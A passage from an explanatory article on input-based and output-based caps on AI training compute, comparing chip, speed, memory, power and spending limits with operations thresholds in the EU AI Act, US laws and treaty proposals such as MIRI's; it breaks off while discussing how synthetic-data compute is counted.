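# Input-based and output-based caps on AI training compute, and how long they last as technology changes

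## What a cap on training compute can limit

A cap on training compute forbids developers to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The aim is to keep developers from building models with dangerous abilities before anyone knows how to control them. Such caps are so far mostly proposals. The laws in force that mention training compute generally let developers exceed a set amount, but require those who do to report, test or secure the model.

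A government or treaty body can set an input-based or an output-based cap. An input-based cap limits what produces computation, such as chips, their speed, their memory or the electric power that runs them. An output-based cap limits what is produced, either the arithmetic that goes into a training run (an operations cap) or the measured ability of the resulting model (a capability cap).

### How computation becomes ability

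A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, called its architecture. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as repeatedly exposing the model to data and adjusting its parameters. For a language model, most of this has traditionally happened in pre-training. The computer takes a stretch of text, uses the current parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of one), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. All of these steps are carried out through multiplications and additions, which are the operations that an operations cap counts.

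In the next phase, post-training, developers refine the model with further techniques. Some improve its reasoning and others make it refuse malicious requests, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many later methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the first phase, in which a predictor is trained on a very large body of data.

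With more compute, a developer can train a larger model, train on more data, or both. Researchers measure how bad a model's predictions are with a quantity called loss. They have found that loss falls fairly smoothly as compute, parameters and data grow together, and these regularities are called scaling laws. Developers have acted on them, and according to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

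A cap on compute fixes a model's loss rather well, but loss is only a technical score. Legislators care about what a model can do, and a cap fixes that only roughly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers argue that such jumps only appear because the tests use all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying improvement is gradual. They may be right, but this does little to reassure a regulator, because success at real tasks, such as writing attack software that works, is often all-or-nothing too.

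Pre-training compute also predicts a model's ability less well than it used to. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, attributes this to the large gains developers now get from later training stages and from letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers.

### Operations, speed and the formula that joins them

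Most operations in training are floating-point operations, or arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is a count of these operations, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures processing speed. The similar abbreviations cause much confusion in legal drafting. The Institute for Law & AI article compares a quantity of compute to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

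Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at peak speed for a week. In practice, chips constantly drop below their peak because they have to wait for data from memory or from other chips across the network. The share of peak speed that a training run achieves is its utilisation. For large runs across many chips, it is typically 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

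Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply these quantities to estimate the compute behind a model:

C = N × P × U × T

C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, U the utilisation, and T the training time in seconds. (Their other method starts from the model's design and the amount of training data, and counts the operations directly.)

Take 16 Nvidia H100s, the generation after the A100. Each has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, or 990 TFLOP/s, in the 16-bit number format common in training. Suppose that utilisation is 40% and that the chips run for a year, which is about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

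C = 16 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

In about five weeks, a cluster of two ordinary eight-chip servers would pass the level of training compute at which GPT-3 began to do arithmetic. Frontier models use far more. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Reaching 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation takes about 8,000 H100s running for a year, or 32,000 running for three months.

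Time and utilisation in the formula both matter to anyone who drafts a cap. A limit on the number and speed of chips restricts how fast operations accumulate, but a developer can still reach a higher total by running the chips for longer. The same 16 chips perform 4 × 10^23 FLOP in two years. Utilisation is the factor outsiders can see least well, and the 16 chips' total for a year is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP if it is 30% and 2.5 × 10^23 if it is 50%.

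### Where a cap can sit

The formula covers the middle of a longer chain. Electricity powers chips, the chips perform operations over time, and those operations, combined with data and a training method, produce a model with certain abilities.

An H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by a further 1.08 for cooling and other overheads of a modern data centre. The 16 chips in the example therefore need about 22 kilowatts, and the 8,000 chips need about 11 megawatts.

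An input-based cap can restrict N, the combined speed N × P, or the power supply. A limit on memory acts through U, because a chip that must wait for data runs below its peak speed. A limit on the connections between chips works the same way, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists one among its possible enforcement mechanisms. Heim and Koessler point out that a cluster can run finished models as well as train new ones, so a cap on clusters restricts both activities, whereas a cap on training operations does not limit running them.

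An operations cap applies to C itself, whether the developer used many chips briefly or a few chips for years, and whether the chips were old or new.

A capability cap applies to what training produces. A current example is Pachocki's proposal of November 2026. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can better understand and monitor what AI systems do. Perplexity is equivalent to loss, and a lower value means better prediction. Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses some of what matters, since step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

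A cap on capabilities targets the danger more directly than a cap on compute, but it takes effect later. A developer can calculate how many operations a planned run will use before it starts, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists. A regulator who relies on a capability cap must therefore either trust a forecast or test the model during training and stop the run before the model exceeds the cap.

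Writers differ on what counts as an input and what counts as an output. Sastry and colleagues list compute, data and algorithms as the inputs to AI development, and trained models as the output. The Institute for Law & AI article likewise classes compute, data and parameters as inputs. By these definitions, a limit on training FLOP is an input-based cap, and only a limit on ability is output-based. Operations can be classed either way because a data centre produces them and a model consumes them.

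The step from operations to ability does not stay fixed, because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute for the same result. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given level of ability requires, and it rises as methods improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Suppose that an ability which took 10^25 FLOP in the base year now takes half of that. A run of 10^25 FLOP today then has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25, and an operations cap does nothing about the doubling. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than the plain count of operations, but much harder to measure. The same concern lies behind some of the interest in perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a staff member of METR, an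 organisation that measures what AI models can do, who calls perplexity a much better direction than compute alone because so much recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. (The staff member was speaking personally, and doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric.)

### Prohibitions and reporting thresholds

A prohibition makes training above a certain level of compute unlawful, while a reporting threshold allows it but imposes duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, set a similar threshold at 10^26 operations. It also required reports on computing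 clusters above a certain speed, so a reporting threshold, like a prohibition, can be input-based.

Licensing falls between the two. The Institute for Law & AI article describes an American bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, that would require developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training. It also describes proposals with a top tier beyond which no one may develop or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational consortium for AI safety or a training run with strong evidence that it is safe.

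Most published arguments for using training compute in regulation support it as a filter that selects models for further scrutiny, so they give weaker support to a prohibition. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They conclude that high training compute should trigger scrutiny, and that tests of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs. If a filter selects a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and carries on. A prohibition would prevent that model from being trained, so no later test could correct the mistake.

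Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and to stop trying to track a specific level of capability, which gets steadily harder as algorithms improve. A cap cannot follow this advice, because a prohibition has to keep developers below a specific level of capability. A ban that takes its threshold from a reporting law is therefore using a number that the law's drafters chose for an easier task.

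### Why regulators reached for compute

Regulators could in principle control data, algorithms or finished models, but these are all information, which people can copy with almost no effort. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute different.

- It is detectable. Training at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that consume a great deal of power.
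- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, and its owner or a government can keep others from using it.
- It is quantifiable: people can measure, report and verify amounts of it.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A small number of firms dominate several steps in the making of AI chips, including design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuit patterns.

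Heim and Koessler also see two practical advantages in a training compute threshold. Developers can estimate a run's compute before it begins, and because large amounts of compute are expensive, the threshold applies to the richest companies but not to small firms or universities.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring a model's training compute, but they did not think the details critical because the totals were growing so quickly. That seems reasonable for a reporting threshold. Under a prohibition, however, whether a training run was a crime can depend on how a disagreement over a factor of two is resolved.

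The other three properties belong to chips. A count of operations has no location or supply chain, and an inspector can check it only through the hardware that performed the operations or the developer's records. A cap on operations therefore depends on some knowledge of the hardware, even if it does not restrict the hardware. The three properties apply even less to a model's ability, since anyone who holds the file containing a finished model can copy it.

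Some dangers also involve so little compute that neither a hardware limit nor an operations limit would catch them. The Institute for Law & AI article cites MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Sastry and colleagues accept that narrow models like this require other measures, and propose reserving compute controls for industrial-scale computing.

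## Limiting the hardware: chips, speed, memory and power

A cap on hardware has to separate the machines that could train a dangerous model from the many more that could not, or that could but are used for other work. Drafters have mostly tried to do this using the number of chips, their combined speed and their memory, though electric power and spending are also possible measures. Most of these rules only require owners to register or report their hardware. A ban on computing above a certain speed has only been proposed.

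### Counting chips

A cap on the number of chips has to specify which chips it covers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines "advanced hardware" as chips with which someone could build an AI system above the draft's lower threshold, 10^21 FLOP. The definition sets no time limit. A single H100 at 40% utilisation performs 10^21 operations in about a month, and a chip with a twentieth of its speed does so in under two years. Read literally, the definition therefore covers individual chips in ordinary workstations. The draft also requires states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of this hardware, but gives no number for "large".

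A limit on the number of chips also ignores differences in their speed. Sixteen A100s have a combined peak speed of about 5,000 TFLOP/s and 16 H100s have about 15,840, so a 16-chip limit allows H100 owners about three times as much computation. Drafters avoid this problem by converting any set of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed, which makes the rule a limit on speed.

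Chip makers and their customers know the numbers best, but outsiders can learn a good deal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch could place only 15% of the chips in particular facilities, though it looked only for large facilities. Finding out who owns a chip is evidently much easier than finding out where it is, and a limit on each site depends on knowing where the chips are. This is why several proposals add chip registries and location checks.

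The lawful uses at risk from hardware limits are mostly professional. Miotti argues in *Taking control* (2023) that the hardware for advanced AI differs so much from consumer hardware that governments could monitor it without troubling ordinary users. This is fair for laptops and games consoles, but the distinction does not protect university laboratories or companies that only run finished models, because both use the same chips that developers train on.

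### Adding up their speed

Speed is a better measure than a count, but the rule has to specify a number format. Chips work faster on shorter numbers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists 16 H100s at 15,840 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and at twice that with 8-bit numbers. American export rules avoid the problem with a unit called total processing performance, which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 in the longer format and 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 in the shorter. (Confusingly, 15,840 is also the combined speed of 16 H100s in TFLOP/s, so anyone who meets the figure in a draft should check the unit.)

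If a limit doesn't specify a number format, people can disagree several-fold about what it allows. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which implies that a B200 is about ten times as fast as an H100. In 16-bit arithmetic, chips of the B200's generation are only about 2.3 times as fast, so he presumably counted the B200s in a much shorter format.

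Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s, on running a model, and a separate limit of 10^27 FLOP on training. He measures running speed as the computation behind each new output divided by the time since the previous output. For a model that runs steadily, this is about the speed of the cluster it runs on. The speed limit is meant to keep AI systems from operating too quickly, which a cap on training cannot do. Under his proposal, any cluster with fast connections and a capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need extra verification, including regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing.

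The 2023 treaty draft has no speed limit, since its numerical thresholds are all in operations. A later plan by Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025), does have one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it prohibits speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s and requires a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s. They list both figures only as processing speeds, without specifying whether the limits apply to a cluster, to training or to running a model.

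In the United States, 10^20 FLOP/s has also served as a reporting threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an overview by an American law firm, explains that President Biden's executive order applied it to single data centres with 100 Gbit/s networking. (Rahman gives 300 Gbit/s, for the order together with the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in order to implement it.)

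If a speed limit does apply to training, it sets a minimum duration for every run. With S as the permitted speed, the formula for training compute rearranges to:

T = C ÷ (S × U)

Suppose a treaty also applied the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s to training clusters. A run of 10^27 FLOP at full speed would then take 10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. No large run reaches full speed, and at 40% utilisation the same run would take about 290 days. Under a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, it would take more than three years at full speed and nearly eight at 40% utilisation.

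Whether a developer would wait that long depends on how fast everything else improves, because a long run can lose to a shorter one that starts later on better chips. Rahman takes a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment, each expressed as the natural logarithm of the growth factor. At recent rates (1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year), the answer is about four and a half months. For a world under a strict treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%, which gives about two years.

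If a treaty slows research, developers gain more from longer training runs, so a speed limit alone allows more total compute. At 40% utilisation, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s holds a developer who follows the formula to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP under recent conditions, but to about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the slower scenario.

### Memory and the MIRI cluster definition

The lowest hardware threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until developers can build it safely. Owners would have to register every "covered chip cluster" with a coalition of states led by the United States and China, and accept monitoring. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives the definition. Originally it covered any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, with more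 computing capacity than 16 H100s. MIRI states this both as 15,840 TFLOP/s and as 253,440 TFLOP-bit/s, which is the same speed multiplied by 16 bits. Chips form a networked cluster if any one of these conditions holds:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they work together over a network.

Sixteen H100s with their servers and networking cost about $800,000 at the prices Rahman uses. At 40% utilisation they need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the level above which the agreement would ban training. The other proposals set their thresholds far higher.

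| Rule or proposal | Speed | H100s, roughly | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | a single data centre | report |
| Aguirre, upper limit | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | running a model | prohibition |
| *A Narrow Path*, upper limit | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | unspecified in Koopmanschap and Barten | prohibition |
| Aguirre, lower limit | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | a connected cluster | extra verification |
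| *A Narrow Path*, lower limit | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | unspecified in Koopmanschap and Barten | licence |
| MIRI | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 16 | a cluster | registration and monitoring |

MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links inside AI data centres but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or an ordinary business. Individuals would therefore not break the rule by accident. MIRI also assumed that slower connections were impractical for training a large model.

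The last condition in the definition already covered scattered machines that train a model together. MIRI concedes that this was hard to enforce, because an inspector who found one small site would have to show that it worked with others. So in April 2026 MIRI announced a further test, which also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

While chips train a model, they have to hold its parameters and various working values in the fast memory attached to them, so the memory at a site limits the size of model it can train on its own. A rule that counts only speed sets no limit on memory. The 80 GB version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of the speed, so a site just under the speed limit could have about 4,000 GB of memory with A100s and 1,280 GB with H100s. Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimates that the new test cuts the largest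 model an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

A developer who wanted to stay unregistered would then have to train a model too small for the amount of computation, or split a larger one across sites and lose efficiency. Rahman estimates that the developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a model of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. This lower figure is safer to quote than the claim in MIRI's announcement that the cost nearly doubles, which is for "frontier-scale" models, a vaguer target.

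Memory is also fairly easy to observe. A chip's published specifications list its memory size, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

The definition needs more careful wording because it uses the broad term "accelerator memory", while MIRI's explanation and Rahman's paper both refer to high-bandwidth memory. Studios that render films often use graphics chips with a different type of memory. Rahman counts these studios among the users the test would exempt, but a big enough studio would have to register under the broader term.

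Rahman also expects the test to exempt workstations with four to eight chips and the standard eight-chip H100 server, which has 640 GB. He describes the clusters it would cover as having 4,000 GB or more, usually on 17 or more chips, but the test's memory limit is only 1,280 GB. Nine of Nvidia's GH200 chips, with 144 GB each, exceed that. So do seven of the chips in its newer GB200 racks, and eight of those also exceed the speed limit. The owner of a single server of that generation might therefore have to register it. A small laboratory could cope with registration, but not with a ban at the same level.

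### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally keep the chips for a training run together, because the chips constantly exchange results over very fast links. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work alone and exchange compressed results less often. This is a problem for any limit that applies to one cluster at a time, because a developer could split a run across several clusters. In May 2026 Rahman published estimates of what such a run would cost if every site stayed within MIRI's original speed limit. He based them on a simulator that he fitted to published experiments.

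Passing 10^24 FLOP takes about $1.6 million of hardware in his model. Passing 10^25, the threshold in the European AI Act, takes $31 million, about three times the cost of doing it in one cluster. Passing 10^26, the threshold in a Californian transparency law, takes $3.8 billion, which is more than 120 times the cost of passing 10^25 for ten times the operations.

The developer also gets a weaker model for its money than the number of operations suggests. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model no better than an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster. A hardware limit therefore still somewhat limits how capable the model is, even when it fails to keep the developer below a threshold set in operations.

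The same results suggest that the memory test would raise the minimum cost at 10^25 but not at 10^24 or 10^26, where the cheapest arrangements in the simulator already have no more than 1,280 GB at each site.

All these figures are extrapolations. The largest published run of the kind Rahman studies, which trained a model called Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the lowest threshold he considers. He fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies in training at once, and his scenarios go far beyond both. He also makes the generous assumption that the developer has enough fresh text for the largest runs. He thinks the general finding that dispersed training can cross the thresholds is robust, but that the exact values above 10^26 are very uncertain.

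A frontier data centre is too large and uses too much power to hide, whereas a small site looks like many other buildings. But dispersing training across small sites takes more chips, premises and staff, so there are more purchases to trace and more people who might report the operation. Rahman builds on this by recommending, besides the memory test, chip registries with location checks, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and ordinary financial and intelligence work.

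He rates the whistleblower schemes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, because one country's scheme reaches few insiders in another country's programme. He gives the memory test and the inspections a medium rating against both. He advises against limiting internet bandwidth, which would burden everyone else enormously, and against monitoring internet traffic, which he expects to achieve very little. He thinks no single measure would stop a determined state.

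His results also weaken the case for MIRI's 25 Gbit/s condition. If training can proceed over slower connections, the condition still identifies ordinary clusters, but separate sites linked below that speed are not necessarily harmless.

### Electric power and buildings

A power limit would be set in megawatts, and its drafter would have to specify where to measure the power. The rest of the server and the cooling nearly double the power used by the chips. A 10 MW limit would therefore allow about 14,000 H100s if it applied to the chips alone, but about 7,300 if it applied to the whole site. None of the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collect from eight proposals is in megawatts. Several of the proposals use power consumption to look for hidden sites, which is probably the better use for it.

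Electricity companies can detect a large, steady load on their networks, so a government with their cooperation can too. But they cannot easily tell what the power is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, likely too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and most data centres have nothing to do with training AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospitals also draw power around the clock.

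Lowering the limit to 0.1 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with about 100 H100s, raises the estimate to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres. A load of that size is also no larger than that of a mid-sized commercial customer, of which there are millions. Yet 100 H100s is still six times the number MIRI would let an owner keep unregistered, so a power limit low enough to serve MIRI's purpose would apply to a large part of the economy.

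A ban on new data centres is a cruder version of the same idea. Leahy and Alfour campaign for a prohibition on superintelligent AI, but in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* they oppose a data centre ban in the United States. They argue that it does not address the dangers directly and that companies could still build dangerous AI, because existing sites would stay open. Hospitals, banks and everyone else who rents computing would compete for the space in those sites.

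### Spending

Spending is the input that a company's accountants already record. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggests that regulation might apply to companies that spend a certain amount a year on AI research and development, or on compute. It wants rules to cover what a developer does as a whole, including how the developer protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by insiders. A spending trigger fits this aim because it selects companies instead of models.

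Spending would work less well as a cap. The rule would have to separate the cost of training from the cost of running models for customers, and a cloud company that buys chips to rent out would look like an enormous developer. Rahman cites an estimate that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much chip speed each year as the year before, so a fixed budget would buy nearly five times as much after five years. Auditors and tax authorities can check a private company's books, but a state laboratory may publish no accounts and pay no market prices. Records of large purchases are still useful evidence that someone is assembling a cluster.

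### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025 and later withdrew, is the closest a government has come to a hardware cap. It sorted countries into tiers and limited how much computing hardware those in the middle tier could import. It set the limits in total processing performance, so they covered any mix of chips. A leaked draft set a country's limit at 507 million units, equivalent to about 32,000 H100s at 15,840 units each.

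An export limit has a practical advantage over most of the proposals above. The authority that issues the licences can count the hardware before it leaves, so it does not have to search for it afterwards. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected the licensing system to make illegal re-exports much harder. It also thought the rule favoured Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign competitors and smaller cloud companies, and endangered the plans of firms building data centres in middle-tier countries. These firms were mostly doing lawful business, and the limit affected them because of where they were building.

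The rule limited where chips could go but left American developers free to build clusters of any size at home. Even in a middle-tier country, a cap on total chip imports does not prevent a large training run. If such a country had imported everything the leaked draft allowed and put it all in one cluster, a developer there could have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

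## Limiting the operations used in training

An operations cap applies to the total work in a training run, so a developer cannot get around it by running the chips for longer or spreading the work over several sites. The operations are hard to count, however, because someone has to decide which ones belong to a model, and the usual ways of adding them up are only approximate.

### Laws that use the count as a trigger

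The European Union has the most detailed rule in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text of 27 July 2026). The provider must then meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a provider can contest the presumption. The provider must present evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and it cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A prohibition could have similar exemptions,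 but developers would have to argue their case before training, when they can only forecast the model's capabilities.

The Commission's guidelines also include a lower threshold, treating training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Their examples of models that fall outside the rules at 10^24 FLOP do only one kind of task, such as playing chess, transcribing speech or modelling the weather. A ban on all training above 10^24 FLOP would stop a larger version of the weather model unless it included a similar exception.

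Providers must estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. If it will exceed 10^25 operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. Otherwise, they must keep tracking the total throughout the model's development. Erben and colleagues think a developer is typically certain of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before pre-training begins. An authority that relied on these notices to stop a forbidden run would have little time to act.

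The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Restricting access is the closest the Act comes to banning a general-purpose model, but it applies to what companies may offer in Europe, and the Act does not make any amount of training unlawful.

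The American thresholds are higher. The revoked Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies from 10^26 operations. Developers above that level must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26. Illinois's SB 315 also attaches duties to large training runs.

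All of these rules impose duties, but none forbids a training run because of its size. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that the European and US federal thresholds attach no duties to the computation a model performs after training.

### Proposals to prohibit training

The proposed thresholds for a ban differ by up to a factor of a thousand. MIRI's draft agreement is the strictest: it would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. A 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would ban runs above 10^25. Miotti and Wasil put the threshold at 10^27, as does Aguirre.

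Aguirre combines the ban with milder rules at lower levels. Companies operating in the United States would have to register any training run above 10^25 FLOP. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. A developer could avoid strict liability by staying below a compute threshold of at most 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. The ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP would begin as a request from the American government to companies and gain legal force later through an international agreement.

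| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 | sign that a model is general-purpose | in use, not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | in force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | report | revoked |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | publish and report | in force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | publish and report | from January 2027 |
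| MIRI, lower level | 10^22 | monitoring | proposal |
| MIRI, upper level | 10^24 | prohibition | proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | prohibition | proposal |
| Aguirre, lower level | 10^25 | registration | proposal |
| Aguirre, upper level | 10^27 | prohibition | proposal |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^27 | prohibition | proposal |

Erben and colleagues put pre-training at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. That is 38 times MIRI's limit and nearly four times that of Al Ramiah and colleagues, but only 4% of Aguirre's. The two lower limits would therefore restrict developers to smaller training runs than they carried out in 2024, while the higher ones would leave room for growth.

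Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations within months. A prohibition at that level would stop all of them.

MIRI's proposal would monitor even relatively small training runs, starting at 10^22 operations. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs that many in less than ten months, and the Commission does not normally regard a model as general-purpose until its training has used ten times as many. But MIRI's hardware rule lets an owner keep up to 16 H100s unregistered, so many runs in the monitored range could take place on hardware that the coalition has no record of.

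### What belongs in the count

Counting operations is straightforward when a developer trains a single model, in a single run, only on human writing. Developers now do much more than this, and the same project can fall above or below a cap depending on which operations the rule counts. The table compares the Commission's guidelines, SB 53 and the definitions in an appendix to Aguirre's essay.

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Aguirre |
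|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | counts | counts | counts |
| Generating synthetic data | counts, unless the data are public | not mentioned | counts, along with training the model that generated them |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | does not count | not mentioned | counts |
| Failed runs and experiments | do not count | not mentioned | do not count if people discarded them |
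| Training models that are later merged | counts | not mentioned | counts, by implication |
| Low-precision arithmetic | every operation counts as one | includes integer operations; precision not mentioned | not settled |

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. All three sets of rules include both, although Aguirre names only fine-tuning and covers the rest with a general phrase.

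Whether a cap counted post-training used to make little difference. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on examples took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. But they cite an estimate that post-training used about 20% of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for because most of the compute can go into generating the attempts a model learns from. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move during this practice, and only about 10^11 to train on the result. A rule that counted only the operations that directly change the parameters would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the practice games, because they depend on the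 model's state at that moment and would be of little use for training another model. The Commission's general rule would also include them, since it covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

The Commission uses the narrower definition for its lower threshold. For 10^23, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters, while for 10^25 it counts the cumulative total. A drafter who copies both numbers into one treaty would therefore be combining thresholds that measure different things.

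The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main pre-training run as work on the same model. A model that has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP at release can therefore pass 10^25 a year later through updates. Under a ban, the developer could not update it past that point, even to make it safer. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to tell safety techniques from those that add capabilities, and some do both.

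If a different company modifies the model, the Commission asks whether the change is significant. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains the Commission's suggested test, under which the company also becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This spares small firms that adapt a model for their customers from being treated as providers. An operations cap could not safely use the same test, because three companies could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total without any of them exceeding the threshold.

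Developers often train a model on synthetic data, which is text that another model has written. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this text, including text that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that could also be used to train other models, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

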